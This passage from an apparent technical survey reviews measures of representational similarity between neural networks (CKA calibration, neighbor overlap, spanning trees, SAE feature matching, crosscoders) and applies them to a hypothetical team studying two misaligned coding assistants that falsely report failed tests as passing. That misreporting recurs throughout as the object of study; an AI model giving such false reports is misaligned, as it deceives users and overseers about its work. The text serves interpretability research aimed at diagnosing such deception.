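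Real activations have a lower chance level because a few directions usually hold much of the variance. Shi and colleagues give the exact average over all ways of shuffling the inputs:

chance CKA = √(D_X · D_Y) / (n − 1)

where D_X and D_Y are the effective numbers of dimensions of the two representations. If both are 50, chance CKA with 1,000 inputs is 0.05, whatever the number of units. The figure of 0.80 is therefore a worst case, but the chance level still varies from layer to layer and from model to model.

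Width also inflates CKA when the similarity is real. Suppose half of each unit's variance comes from a signal that both models share, and the rest is independent noise. With unlimited inputs, CKA would be 0.25. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 units, it is about 0.85, barely above the 0.80 for pure noise. Gröger and colleagues proved that in this setting CKA approaches 1 as the models get wider with the number of inputs fixed.

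Neighbor overlap hardly has this problem. Suppose each neighbor list contains k of the other n − 1 inputs. If two representations are unrelated, each of those inputs has the same chance of being on a given list, so the expected overlap is k/(n − 1), regardless of width. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, this is just under 0.01.

Depth matters because researchers often report only the best-matching pair of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 possible pairs, while two 40-layer models have 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144. The similarity between neighboring layers reduces this effect but does not remove it. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations with random numbers, the best score was clearly higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

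### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues' correction, null calibration, has five steps.

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, exactly as in the original study.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each image is paired with a random caption. Apply the same shuffle to all of that model's layers, compute all the scores again and keep the highest.
3. Repeat this, for example 200 times.
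4. Put the 200 shuffled scores and the observed score in order. The threshold τ is the score below which about 95 percent of them lie, in this case the 191st of 201.
5. Report (observed − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if the result is negative.

A perfect score is still 1 after calibration. In the example with the half-shared signal, the threshold is about 0.80 and the observed score is 0.85, so the calibrated score is about 0.25, the value that unlimited inputs would have given. Step 2 has to include the search for the best pair of layers, because the score still rose with depth when Gröger and colleagues calibrated each pair separately and then took the highest result. Shuffling removes only the similarity that arises between unrelated inputs, not the similarity that even untrained networks may have because they receive the same inputs.

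Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using Huh and colleagues' 1,024 images and captions. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language models' capability. Calibration lowered this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but left it near 0.85 for neighbor overlap. A Gaussian version of CKA that counts only small distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models seemed to match in which inputs are neighbors but not in how far apart those inputs are.

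Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower hypothesis, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighborhoods. They present it as a refinement of Huh and colleagues' hypothesis, because two models that agree on all distances also agree on neighbors. They found the same contrast between CKA and neighbor overlap when they compared language models with video models, though only the larger video models showed a clear rise in overlap.

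### Whether the CKA trend really disappeared

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues traced the lost trend at least partly to how calibration treats the best pair of layers. Chance CKA is highest in the layers with the most effective dimensions, which may not be the ones with the highest observed score, so the threshold can come from one pair of layers and the score from another.

Suppose a small language model has a best score of 0.50, and the highest chance level among its layer pairs is 0.20. Its calibrated score is 0.30/0.80, or 0.38. A larger model has a best score of 0.55, but a different layer pair has a chance level of 0.35, so its calibrated score is 0.20/0.65, or 0.31, and it now ranks below the small model. If the larger model's best-scoring pair also had a chance level of 0.20, calibrating that pair alone would give 0.44 and keep the original order. Gröger and colleagues' threshold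 is still valid for deciding whether any similarity exceeds chance, but it is less suitable for deciding whether similarity grows with model size.

Shi and colleagues measured the effect in four families of language models. In the table, a trend of 1 means the score always rises with model size, and −1 means it always falls.

| Family | Parameters | CKA trend before calibration | CKA trend after calibration |
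|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend held in Pythia, where the observed score grew faster than the threshold, but weakened or reversed in the other three families, where the score did not grow faster. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the models or at the end, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

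Their explanation is plausible but incomplete. They had expected the LLaMA-1 trend to keep its direction if they calibrated each pair of layers before choosing the best, but it reversed to −0.88. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families also had only three sizes each. Three scores can fall in six possible orders, so they would rise with each increase in size by chance one time in six.

Shi and colleagues also found that the neighbor trend, which remained after calibration, can reverse in the BLOOMZ models depending on how extreme activations are handled. Because transformers often have a few units with enormous activations, Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values and then scaled each input's activations to the same length. With this preparation, the trends halfway through the models were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbor overlap, meaning that larger models agreed more with vision models. When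 Shi and colleagues only scaled the activations, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92, meaning that larger models agreed less.

### Neighbors, distances and spanning trees

Unlike CKA, neighbor overlap considers only the nearest inputs and ignores the sizes of the distances, and either difference could explain why the two measures show different trends. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, Junwon You and colleagues tried to separate the two with a measure that covers the whole collection of inputs but ignores the sizes of the distances.

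Each model's minimum spanning tree connects all n inputs using the n − 1 links with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models scored above chance, and more capable models generally scored higher.

Junwon You and colleagues then added a requirement that the distances agree. They scaled the distances in each model and gave each shared link the weight

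exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

where D_X and D_Y are its lengths in the two models and τ is now a tolerance. At τ = 0.01, a difference of 1 percent in length reduces the weight to 0.37. With this setting, neighbor overlap fell to 5.8 percent of its original value and tree overlap to 5.5 percent. Some drop is inevitable under so strict a requirement. The more informative result is that the scores also rose less with capability as the tolerance shrank. Junwon You and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on the distances.

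The evidence for the global half of this conclusion is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbor, because otherwise swapping that link in for one of the input's longer links would shorten the tree. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, about 88 percent of the links shared by vision and language models were these nearest-neighbor links. This helps explain why tree overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbor overlap across the 204 pairs. The other shared links, which carry the global information, exceeded the number expected by chance in at least 93 percent of pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that their number grows with model size.

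Shi and colleagues arrange all these criteria in a lattice, where one criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the first also meets the second. Agreement on all distances is at the top, followed by agreement on all distances up to one overall scale, which is what a CKA of 1 requires, and then agreement on the order of all distances. Below that, the lattice splits into two branches, one with neighbor lists and the other with spanning trees, so a pair of models can meet a criterion on one branch and fail one on the other. Huh and colleagues' claim belongs at the top of the lattice, but their main evidence, neighbor overlap, is near the bottom.

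As the lattice shows, two models could agree on the order of all distances and have a low CKA only because one compresses long distances, like the second contrastive learner. That would favor the hypothesis. Shi and colleagues tested this possibility on 136 pairs of vision and language models by fitting the best order-preserving curve between the two models' distances. The curve typically explained at most about 0.1 percent more of the discrepancy than a straight line did. The models therefore differ in which inputs they place closer together, not merely in how they scale distances.

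### How fine the agreement is

Neighbor overlap also depends on the number of inputs being compared. If a collection of 1,024 images contains only two cars, each car may be the other's nearest neighbor in both models because there are no closer matches. In a collection of millions, a car's nearest neighbor in the vision model may be another car photographed from the same angle, while its nearest neighbor in the language model may be a caption about the same make of car.

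Koepke and colleagues, in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the 1,024 images and captions but looked for their neighbors in larger collections. With 15 million candidates, the overlap between DINOv2 and an OpenLLaMA model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. Models of the same modality, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62. The overlap between images and text was stable only when k grew with the collection, so that the neighbor lists always covered the nearest 1 percent. With a million candidates, more capable language models still overlapped more with the vision model when the lists covered the nearest 1 percent, but not at k = 10.

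Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but not fine structure. If they are right, the local agreement that Gröger and colleagues reported is agreement on broad categories, because ten neighbors out of 1,024 are about 1 percent of the collection.

Shi and colleagues reply that the drop comes at least partly from the change of scale. If k stays at 10 while the collection grows, each input's ten nearest neighbors lie closer to it, so the test becomes stricter. They measured this on nested sets of 256 to 16,384 images. Each doubling reduced the overlap by about a third for pairs of a vision and a language model, by about 14 percent for pairs of vision models, and by less than 1 percent for pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds. A falling score therefore doesn't mean that the models have become less alike. But two identical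 representations would score 1 at every scale, so the reply doesn't refute Koepke and colleagues' main point that the fine structure differs.

The predicted rise in agreement with capability has not continued consistently either. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 55 language models and looked at those that beat the strongest model in Huh and colleagues' study on at least one benchmark. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend line predicted the new models' agreement with the vision model DINOv2 worse than guessing their average would have. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly held. DINOv2 may be limiting the agreement, since they varied its size but did not test newer vision models alongside the newer language models.

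For a team with two misaligned language models, agreement between language models matters more than agreement about images. Koepke and colleagues measured it using long captions of photographs from the ImageNet dataset. They ranked the distances between captions within each object category, and the rank correlations between six language models from different families were 0.94 to 0.98. When they compared vision models with language models, the rank correlation over all distances was only 51 to 58 percent of that between two vision models. CKA gave 83 to 92 percent because it depends mostly on a few large directions that separate broad categories.

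The high agreement between language models supports a limited version of convergence, in which models trained on similar text organize the content of captions in similar ways. It helps little in diagnosing false reports, because if language models from different families routinely agree this closely, two misaligned models will too, and so will a misaligned model and an honest one. Captions of photographs also don't involve situations where a coding assistant might lie about a software test. The surveys compare whole layers, so their results don't show whether two models have the same individual features.

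### What convergence would imply for misalignment

Even if the strongest form of the hypothesis is true, and two coding assistants from different companies represent every event in the world the same way, one could still report a failed test and the other deny it. This could happen, as with the earlier pair with identical hidden activations, because Huh and colleagues' argument doesn't constrain how later layers use the information. The representation in their derivation records how often observations occur together and contains no preference for one outcome over another. A model that predicts text well has to represent both honest and dishonest speakers, and later training can make it act like either.

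Huh and colleagues conclude that if larger models come closer to an accurate model of reality, they should hallucinate less, provided that their training data are rich enough. This applies to falsehoods that come from ignorance. When an assistant correctly represents that a test failed but reports success, the false report does not come from an inaccurate model of the world, and a more accurate model could even make such reports more convincing.

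The argument for convergence also applies only to systems that must do well on many tasks. Huh and colleagues expect special-purpose training to produce shortcuts, and fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples is closer to that kind of training. Two models could therefore converge during pretraining and still learn different mechanisms for the same misbehavior during fine-tuning.

Philosophers have raised a related problem about what the shared representations represent. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across modalities but calls the inference from alignment to an underlying reality unmotivated. One objection is that Huh and colleagues describe the end point in terms of a probability distribution over events, and a distribution is not a representation on which models could converge. Their derivation partly answers this by specifying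 a table of dot products that the learners would share, but the answer holds only in the idealized world.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies the disjunction problem, a long-standing puzzle about what gives a mental state its content, to machine learning. Suppose a direction in both assistants is active whenever tests fail and whenever a user is about to be disappointed, and the two always occur together in the team's data. The direction could represent the failure, the disappointment, or the presence of either, and correlations in those data can't distinguish these possibilities. The paper therefore recommends studying how a system uses its representations in a task. The distinction would affect the choice of remedy, because an assistant that hides failures to avoid disappointing users may also hide missed deadlines, while one that reacts only to failed tests may not.

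If the hypothesis were true, it would still make the team's work easier. Huh and colleagues expect that a simple function can translate between closely aligned representations. The team could then take the direction that produces false reports in the first assistant and calculate where to look for its counterpart in the second. The team would still have to suppress the counterpart and check whether the second assistant's false reports stop.

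## How inputs, layers and training change the score

No single number measures how similar the team's two assistants are. A pair of models has a separate similarity score for every choice of inputs, layers and token positions, and that choice can affect the score more than which models are being compared.

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) lists the ten texts closest to a given text at layers 10 and 30 of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The two lists have no text in common. But the layer 10 list closely resembles the list for layer 20 of another company's model, Gemma-2-9B, and the layer 30 list shares most of its texts with Gemma's later layers. The neighbor overlap between Llama and Gemma can therefore be high or close to zero, depending on which layers are compared.

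The score also depends on which tokens the activations are averaged over. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-14B the captions of 1,024 images and asked it to imagine each scene. They compared its activations with those of the vision model DINOv2 on the images. CKA was 0.184 when they averaged Qwen's activations over the prompt and 0.410 when they averaged over the 128 tokens it generated next. Part of this gap may come from the choice of layer, because they used the final layer by default, while prompt tokens matched the images best at intermediate layers.

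The team would want to compare the assistants while they write their false reports, but the two reports will differ. If each assistant processes its own report, the inputs differ, and if both process the same one, at least one assistant is processing text it didn't write. Wang and colleagues found that processing another model's text changes the activations. As Qwen generated its answer, its similarity to the vision model rose and fell in regular phases. These phases disappeared when another model, OLMo3-7B-Think, processed Qwen's answer. When Qwen processed OLMo's text, the similarity rose and then declined, possibly because OLMo had made factual errors, such as placing a Dublin power station in Canada.

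### Sixteen language models on 800 problems

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether language models are more alike when they reason successfully. They used 200 problems each from tests of mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They mainly studied 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and added two models of about 70 billion as a check. The 16 models came from eight families. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt and sorted the problems by how many of the 14 models solved them. The table gives averages over the 91 pairs of those 14 models.

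| What they compared | CKA | Neighbor overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems (solved by 0 to 4 models) | 0.897 | 0.645 |
| Easy problems (solved by 10 to 14 models) | 0.830 | 0.584 |
| Layers before the "decision" | 0.875 | not reported |
| Layers after the "decision" | 0.274 | not reported |
| Problems on which the two models' answers differed | 0.951 | not reported |
| Problems on which the two models' answers agreed | 0.906 | not reported |
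| Trained models, all problems | 0.612 | 0.435 |
| Untrained models, all problems | 0.864 | 0.592 |

The models were more alike on the problems that most of them got wrong. This was still true with the two largest models included, when CKA was 0.901 on hard problems and 0.839 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that on hard problems the attention heads spread their attention more evenly over the prompt, so every model ends up with something like an average of the text. In the six models they checked, attention was more evenly spread on problems that fewer models solved (correlations of −0.41 to −0.48), but they didn't test whether this causes the similarity.

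The pattern does not hold for every subject. CKA was higher on hard problems than on easy ones by 0.110 in science and 0.084 for common misconceptions, but only by 0.007 in common sense. In mathematics, it was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang propose that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so successful models have to use similar ones, but they acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result. The clock and pizza networks give a reason to doubt the explanation, because they add numbers in two different ways.

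The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 is the largest difference in the table and the hardest to interpret. For each model, Usama and Chang placed the decision at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The information becomes readable at that layer, but the model may compute its answer at a different one. Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers", which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 for the layers after the decision. Until someone repeats the measurement, the drop is weak evidence that language models diverge in their later layers.

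### A shared signal with little effect

Usama and Chang also asked whether models share information about their own correctness and whether they use it. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. The probe was right 66 percent of the time, about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9 percent). They mention no map between the two models' activations in their description of the method, although models of different widths would need one.

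They then removed the directions the probe relied on and counted how many answers changed. On the five problems that all 14 models had solved, 1.5 percent changed, which is about one answer out of at most 70. In a larger test of eight models, on problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5 percent of answers changed on average. Switching off a single attention head changed up to 63 percent of answers in one model, though this disrupts much more than information about correctness.

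Usama and Chang conclude that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it. Their result fits this conclusion but doesn't establish it, partly because they report no specificity control, such as removing random directions. The probe may instead detect that a problem is hard. Such a probe would transfer between models, because models tend to fail on the same problems, and removing its directions would not change the answers. A probe for failed software tests has the same weakness.

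### Too few problems for ordinary CKA

The hard group has 201 problems and the easy group 224, while the models' layers have thousands of units. With so few inputs, even tables of random numbers get a high ordinary CKA, as in the earlier calculation for two layers of equal width. For n inputs and widths d₁ and d₂, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give the approximation

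CKA ≈ 1 / √( (1 + (n + 1)/d₁) · (1 + (n + 1)/d₂) )

With 201 inputs and widths of 2,048 and 4,096, random numbers would have a CKA of 0.93, higher than the 0.897 that Usama and Chang found on hard problems. They report a CKA of 0.912 for the five problems that every model solved, but five rows of random numbers would score above 0.99.

The inflation comes from the diagonal of each input-by-input similarity matrix, which holds each input's dot product with itself. These values are large and positive in any model. Debiased CKA uses an estimator that leaves out the diagonal, so unrelated data score about 0 on average. Usama and Chang give the formula for ordinary CKA and report no debiased values. They cite the problem and say that centering the activations and checking neighbor overlap reduce it. Centering doesn't help, because ordinary CKA already centers the activations.

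Their scores are therefore unreliable as absolute values. The chance level for real activations was probably well below 0.93, but the published figures aren't enough to work out how far below. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the bias grows with the number of dimensions a representation effectively uses. If easy problems spread the activations evenly over 50 dimensions and hard ones over 100, the formula gives chance levels of about 0.18 and 0.33, so CKA could be higher on hard problems even if the models agreed no better on them.

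The difference between hard and easy problems has better support than the scores themselves. The two groups are close in size, and by the formula the difference in size accounts for at most about 0.03 of the 0.067 gap. Neighbor overlap, whose chance level is only about 0.02 here, is also higher on hard problems. Four models without instruction tuning (the later training that makes a model follow requests) show the same pattern, with a CKA of 0.962 on 173 problems that none of them solved and 0.827 on 100 that all of them solved. Having fewer inputs raises the chance level, so the difference in group size would by itself have made the score higher on the solved problems.

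In an unreviewed test by a newcomer to the field, which used debiased CKA and 10,000 texts, average scores between small models from different families were 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.61 for two sizes of Llama. The texts, models and layers all differed from those of Usama and Chang, so debiasing is only one possible reason for the lower scores.

### Similarity without training

The higher scores for untrained models are less likely to be a statistical artifact. Unrelated representations of 800 problems would share less than 1 percent of their five nearest neighbors, but the untrained models shared 59 percent. The likely reason is that they received the same texts, since two problems with many words in common produce similar activations even when the weights are random. Usama and Chang infer that models start out similar and that training makes them less so. But their trained models scored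 0.612 on all problems together and at least 0.830 on both the hard and the easy ones, so the averages probably cover different layers. The comparison with untrained models may therefore depend on which layers were included.

Image classifiers show the opposite pattern. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared four convolutional networks, scoring each fit by cross-validation. Training raised the Procrustes score between networks with different starting weights by 145 percent in the first half of the layers and by 494 percent in the second half. Nearly all of the final similarity appeared during the first pass through the training data, well before accuracy leveled off. If language models behave the same way, two of them would develop most of their similarity early in pretraining, before any fine-tuning that makes them dishonest.

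Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, tried to remove the part of the score that comes from the inputs. They computed a matrix of similarities between the raw images, found the multiple of it that best fitted each network's similarity matrix, and subtracted that multiple before computing CKA. In an example using 20 pictures and the first layer of image classifiers, two networks whose weights they had scrambled with random noise had an ordinary CKA of 0.99, while a trained network and its fine-tuned copy had 0.95. After the correction, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned pair 0.72, so the fine-tuned pair ranked higher, as one would expect. The correction was much less useful in deep layers. In the last four of eight blocks, neither version of CKA reliably distinguished pairs of trained networks from pairs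 of scrambled ones.

### Dogs, cars and other datasets

Broad categories among the inputs can also hide disagreement between models. Re-Align (2026), a workshop on representational alignment, held a contest to find 1,000 images on which about 140 vision models had the lowest average CKA. The winning entry, *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, used almost only images of dogs. When a collection contains dogs, cars and furniture, every competent classifier separates the three groups, and this agreement dominates CKA. If all the images show dogs, centering subtracts what the images have in common, so the score depends on how each model arranges breeds, poses and backgrounds.

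The four-input example shows the same effect. In case B, the two assistants had a CKA of 0.9999 because both separated Python from JavaScript. Subtracting each language's average activations removes that difference and leaves only the second units' activations, which follow unrelated patterns, so CKA falls to 0.

The winning images gave an average CKA of 0.446. This overstates the effect of using dog images, because the entrants searched 6,250 pictures of dogs and wild canids for the ones on which 25 of the models disagreed most. In a second part of the contest, entrants looked for the 20 most similar models. *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment* reached an average CKA of 0.7294 with a cluster of similar convolutional networks and attributes the agreement to their architecture. *Dogs aren’t Cars* reports that the lowest-capacity models were the most similar,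 and suggests that they can't represent anything beyond the broad categories. Two small model organisms could get a high score for the same reason.

Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured how well similarity scores carry over from one dataset to another. They computed CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on 23 datasets, then correlated the scores between datasets. The average correlation was 0.756, so a pair that was relatively similar on one dataset was usually relatively similar on another, with many exceptions. Scores on medical images and pictures of aircraft correlated weakly with scores on most other datasets. Models with similar representations also had similar accuracy on datasets from a single domain, such as flowers, but this link was weak on ImageNet, where many pairs of accurate models had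 dissimilar representations.

### Choosing inputs for a misaligned behavior

No similarity measure can detect the direction behind the false reports if it is inactive on every input used in the comparison, and it may well be inactive on photo captions. Ding and colleagues found that distances on ordinary sentences partly predicted which BERT models would fail on tricky ones, but those models may have relied on shared words in both kinds of sentence. A mechanism that activates only when a test fails would not show up on ordinary sentences. Unusual inputs may also reveal differences that don't appear on ordinary ones. When Kapoor and colleagues tested image classifiers on 17 sets of altered or unfamiliar pictures, the early layers stayed similar, but the deeper layers diverged more the further the pictures were from the training data.

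Using only prompts that make both assistants lie creates two problems. First, a small number of prompts raises the score expected by chance. With 60 prompts and activations spread evenly over 50 dimensions in each model, the chance level of ordinary CKA is about 0.45. Paraphrases add rows but little information, so a thousand versions of ten prompts are closer to ten inputs than to a thousand. Second, if the direction for false reports is equally active on all 60 prompts, centering removes it by subtracting the average, just as it removes what all pictures of dogs have in common. The score would then reflect what varies among the prompts, such as file names and programming languages.

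The inputs therefore have to vary the behavior and keep the subject fixed. For example, the team could give both assistants several hundred coding tasks in which the tests fail, with two versions of each task, one that leads to an honest report and one that leads to a false report. The two versions of a task should differ as little as possible, because anything else that changes with the behavior, such as a mention of a deadline, also raises the score if both assistants represent it. The assistants may lie on different tasks, and keeping only the tasks on which both lie would make them look more alike than they are.

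### Baselines

A score also needs other scores to compare it with, all from the same inputs, layers and token positions.

| Baseline | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| The same models with shuffled inputs | Similarity that arises by chance |
| Untrained versions of both models | Similarity that comes from the architecture and the inputs |
| Copies of one model trained from different starting weights | How high the score gets when only chance separates two models |
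| The aligned versions of both models | Similarity that existed before the misbehavior |
| Both models fine-tuned on harmless examples in the same format | Similarity that any such fine-tuning would produce |

Murphy and colleagues show what can happen without the first baseline. They compared image classifiers with recordings of brain activity from people looking at the same pictures. For the magnetoencephalography recordings, ordinary CKA was just as high after they shuffled the pictures, and debiased CKA was zero. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* uses the third baseline. It compares small transformers with two kinds of recurrent network on five artificial tasks, and sets the scores between architectures against those between copies of one architecture with different random seeds.

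Comparisons with the honest versions of the assistants matter most for the team's question. Suppose the two dishonest assistants have a debiased CKA of 0.60. If each also scores 0.60 with the honest version of the other, the score gives no evidence of a shared cause for the false reports. If those mixed pairs score only 0.45 and the two honest versions score 0.60 with each other, the training that made the assistants dishonest has changed both in similar ways. The change could still come from the format of the training examples if, for instance, both learned from the same short test reports. Fine-tuning both on honest reports in that format would show how much of the difference is due to the format.

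## Matching sparse-autoencoder features between models

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) allow a finer comparison than similarity scores for whole layers. The team can train an SAE on each coding assistant, find a latent in the first that is active just before false reports, and look for its counterpart in the second. A good match would support the fourth of the five claims about the assistants, that they have matching features. The difficulty is deciding which latents correspond.

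### Why numbers and directions do not identify a latent

Latent 412 in one SAE doesn't correspond to latent 412 in another, because the order of the latents depends on random starting values. Feature directions can't be compared directly between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B either, because their residual streams have 2,304 and 3,584 dimensions. Even models of equal width have this problem, because a transformer's residual stream can be rotated in almost any way without changing the output, as long as the weights that read from and write to it are rotated to match.

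McCann (2026), in *Features of SAEs are universal*, tested this on nine copies of the small language model Pythia-70m trained from different starting weights. McCann used an SAE trained on one copy to reconstruct the activations of the others, and scored the results by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation. The average score was negative at every layer from the second block on, and the lowest was −2.11. McCann then used the Procrustes method to find the best rotation of each copy's activations onto those of the first. After the rotation, the same SAE scored between 0.85 and 0.99.

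The failure before rotation is good evidence that raw directions are not comparable, but the recovery afterwards is weaker evidence that the copies share features. In a calibration test, random vectors that contained no features but had the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98. McCann also reports that the SAEs' directions matched across copies before rotation, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the rotations between copies look completely random, because in 512 dimensions the best match for a direction among 16,000 unrelated ones has a cosine of only about 0.2.

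### Pairing latents by the texts that activate them

Researchers usually match latents by which inputs activate them. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) does this for several pairs of language models, then compares how the matched latents are arranged in each model.

1. Run the same text through both models and record the strength of every latent at every token. Lan and colleagues used 30,000 tokens for the Pythia models and 22,500 for most of the Gemma models.
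2. Correlate each latent in the first SAE with every latent in the second, and pair it with the one that has the highest correlation.
3. Discard weak or uninformative pairs. These include pairs with a correlation below 0.1, pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs with no keyword in common among the five tokens that activate each latent most. Where several latents have the same partner, discard those pairs as well.
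4. Put the directions of the remaining latents into two matrices, with paired latents in the same row, and compare the matrices using SVCCA and representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA lists the distances between all latents in each model and computes the rank correlation between the two lists.
5. Shuffle the pairs, compute the scores again, and repeat this to see what scores arise by chance.

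The rows in step 4 are latents, whereas the rows in earlier comparisons were inputs. Step 4 tests whether latents that point in similar directions in one model, such as those for "Monday" and "Tuesday", have partners that do so in the other. Both measures ignore rotations, so the models don't need to share coordinates. Step 1 requires the two models to split text into the same tokens, which rules out many pairs of models from different companies.

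The table shows three of the comparisons. The last one is between a model and its own instruction-tuned version.

| Models and layers | Share of pairs kept | SVCCA | SVCCA with shuffled pairs | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B (layer 11) and Gemma-2-9B (layer 21) | 10 to 30 percent | 0.70 | 0.009 | 0.195 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B (layer 25) | 7 percent | 0.30 | not reported | not reported |
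| Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-1-2B-Instruct (layer 12) | about 50 percent | 0.84 | 0.008 | 0.25 |

Middle layers usually had the highest similarity scores. Lan and colleagues compared Pythia-70m, which has six layers, with Pythia-160m, which has twelve, and found that layers 2 and 3 of the smaller model were most similar to layers 4 to 7 of the larger one. Almost all pairs of layers scored significantly above chance, except those that included the first layer of either model.

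Lan and colleagues also compared groups of latents that respond to related words, such as words for emotions. The table gives the SVCCA scores and, in brackets, the average score for shuffled pairs from the same group.

| Group | Pythia-70m (layer 3) and Pythia-160m (layer 5) | Gemma-1-2B (layer 12) and Gemma-2-2B (layer 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 (0.05), 228 latents | 0.46 (0.06), 228 latents |
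| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07), 126 latents | 0.54 (0.07), 105 latents |
| Nature | 0.50 (0.12), 46 latents | 0.30 (0.11), 51 latents |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14), 32 latents | 0.39 (0.17), 21 latents |
| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15), 31 latents | 0.66 (0.15), 36 latents |
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15), 24 latents | 0.60 (0.12), 35 latents |

All of these scores are significantly above chance except the one for countries in the Gemma models (p = 0.07). None of the groups concerns honesty or any other aspect of a model's own conduct.

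### What the scores cover

These results describe a selected minority of latents. Lan and colleagues typically removed about 80 percent of the pairs before computing a score, and the selection favored latents that respond to the same words. Selection can change the score substantially. For one pair of layers in the Pythia models, removing latents that shared a partner raised it from 0.03 to 0.35. Shuffling doesn't correct for this because it only rearranges the remaining latents.

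Each SVCCA score may also compare only a single direction in each model, rather than the whole arrangement of latents. Lan and colleagues describe the score as the average of the top canonical correlations, but the scores for shuffled pairs are about what a single correlation would give. Two unrelated lists of n numbers have an average absolute correlation of about √(2/(πn)), which is 0.16 for 24 latents, 0.12 for 46, 0.07 for 126 and 0.05 for 228. The shuffled scores for the Pythia groups of those sizes were 0.15, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.05. An average over several fitted correlations would have been clearly higher. If only one direction was compared, the 0.83 for emotions means that the paired latents lie in a similar order along one main direction, perhaps from pleasant to unpleasant, and the rest of their arrangement could differ. The much lower RSA scores, which depend on all the distances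 between latents, are consistent with this.

Another control has a similar weakness. To check that the similarity didn't come from the text alone, Lan and colleagues compared an SAE trained on Pythia-70m with one trained on a copy whose weights were random except in the embedding layer. The similarity scores were very low, and only about 1 percent of feature pairs remained after filtering. But they trained these SAEs on 100 million tokens, far fewer than the roughly 8 billion used for the published Pythia SAEs in their main experiments. With SAEs of this lower quality, only 2 to 4 percent of pairs remained even when both models were properly trained.

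Small text samples are also a problem for rare features. Suppose a latent is active on only one of 22,500 tokens. Any latent in the other SAE that is active on that token and no other has a correlation of 1 with it, even if the two latents represent different things. A latent for false reports about software tests could easily be this rare in ordinary web text.

### One dictionary for both models

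Instead of matching two dictionaries, researchers can train a single one for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, the crosscoder, and Thasarathan and colleagues (2025) introduced another, the universal SAE, which Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, describes as one SAE trained jointly over several vision models. In both, each latent has one strength f for a given input but a separate direction in each model:

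x_A ≈ b_A + f₁d₁ᴬ + f₂d₂ᴬ + …

x_B ≈ b_B + f₁d₁ᴮ + f₂d₂ᴮ + …

The two directions of a latent therefore correspond by construction and don't have to be paired afterwards. The method assumes that a feature has proportional strengths in both models on the same input. It can also create shared latents where the models have different features. Suppose assistant A has a feature for failed tests, assistant B has one for users who are about to be disappointed, and the two always occur together in the training texts. One shared latent can then reconstruct both features, and it counts only once toward the limit on active latents, where two separate latents would count twice. A shared latent is therefore a hypothesis that the models share a feature, and the team would have to test it on inputs that separate the two candidate features, such as a failed test that no user cares about.

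### Sparse features often agree better than dense activations

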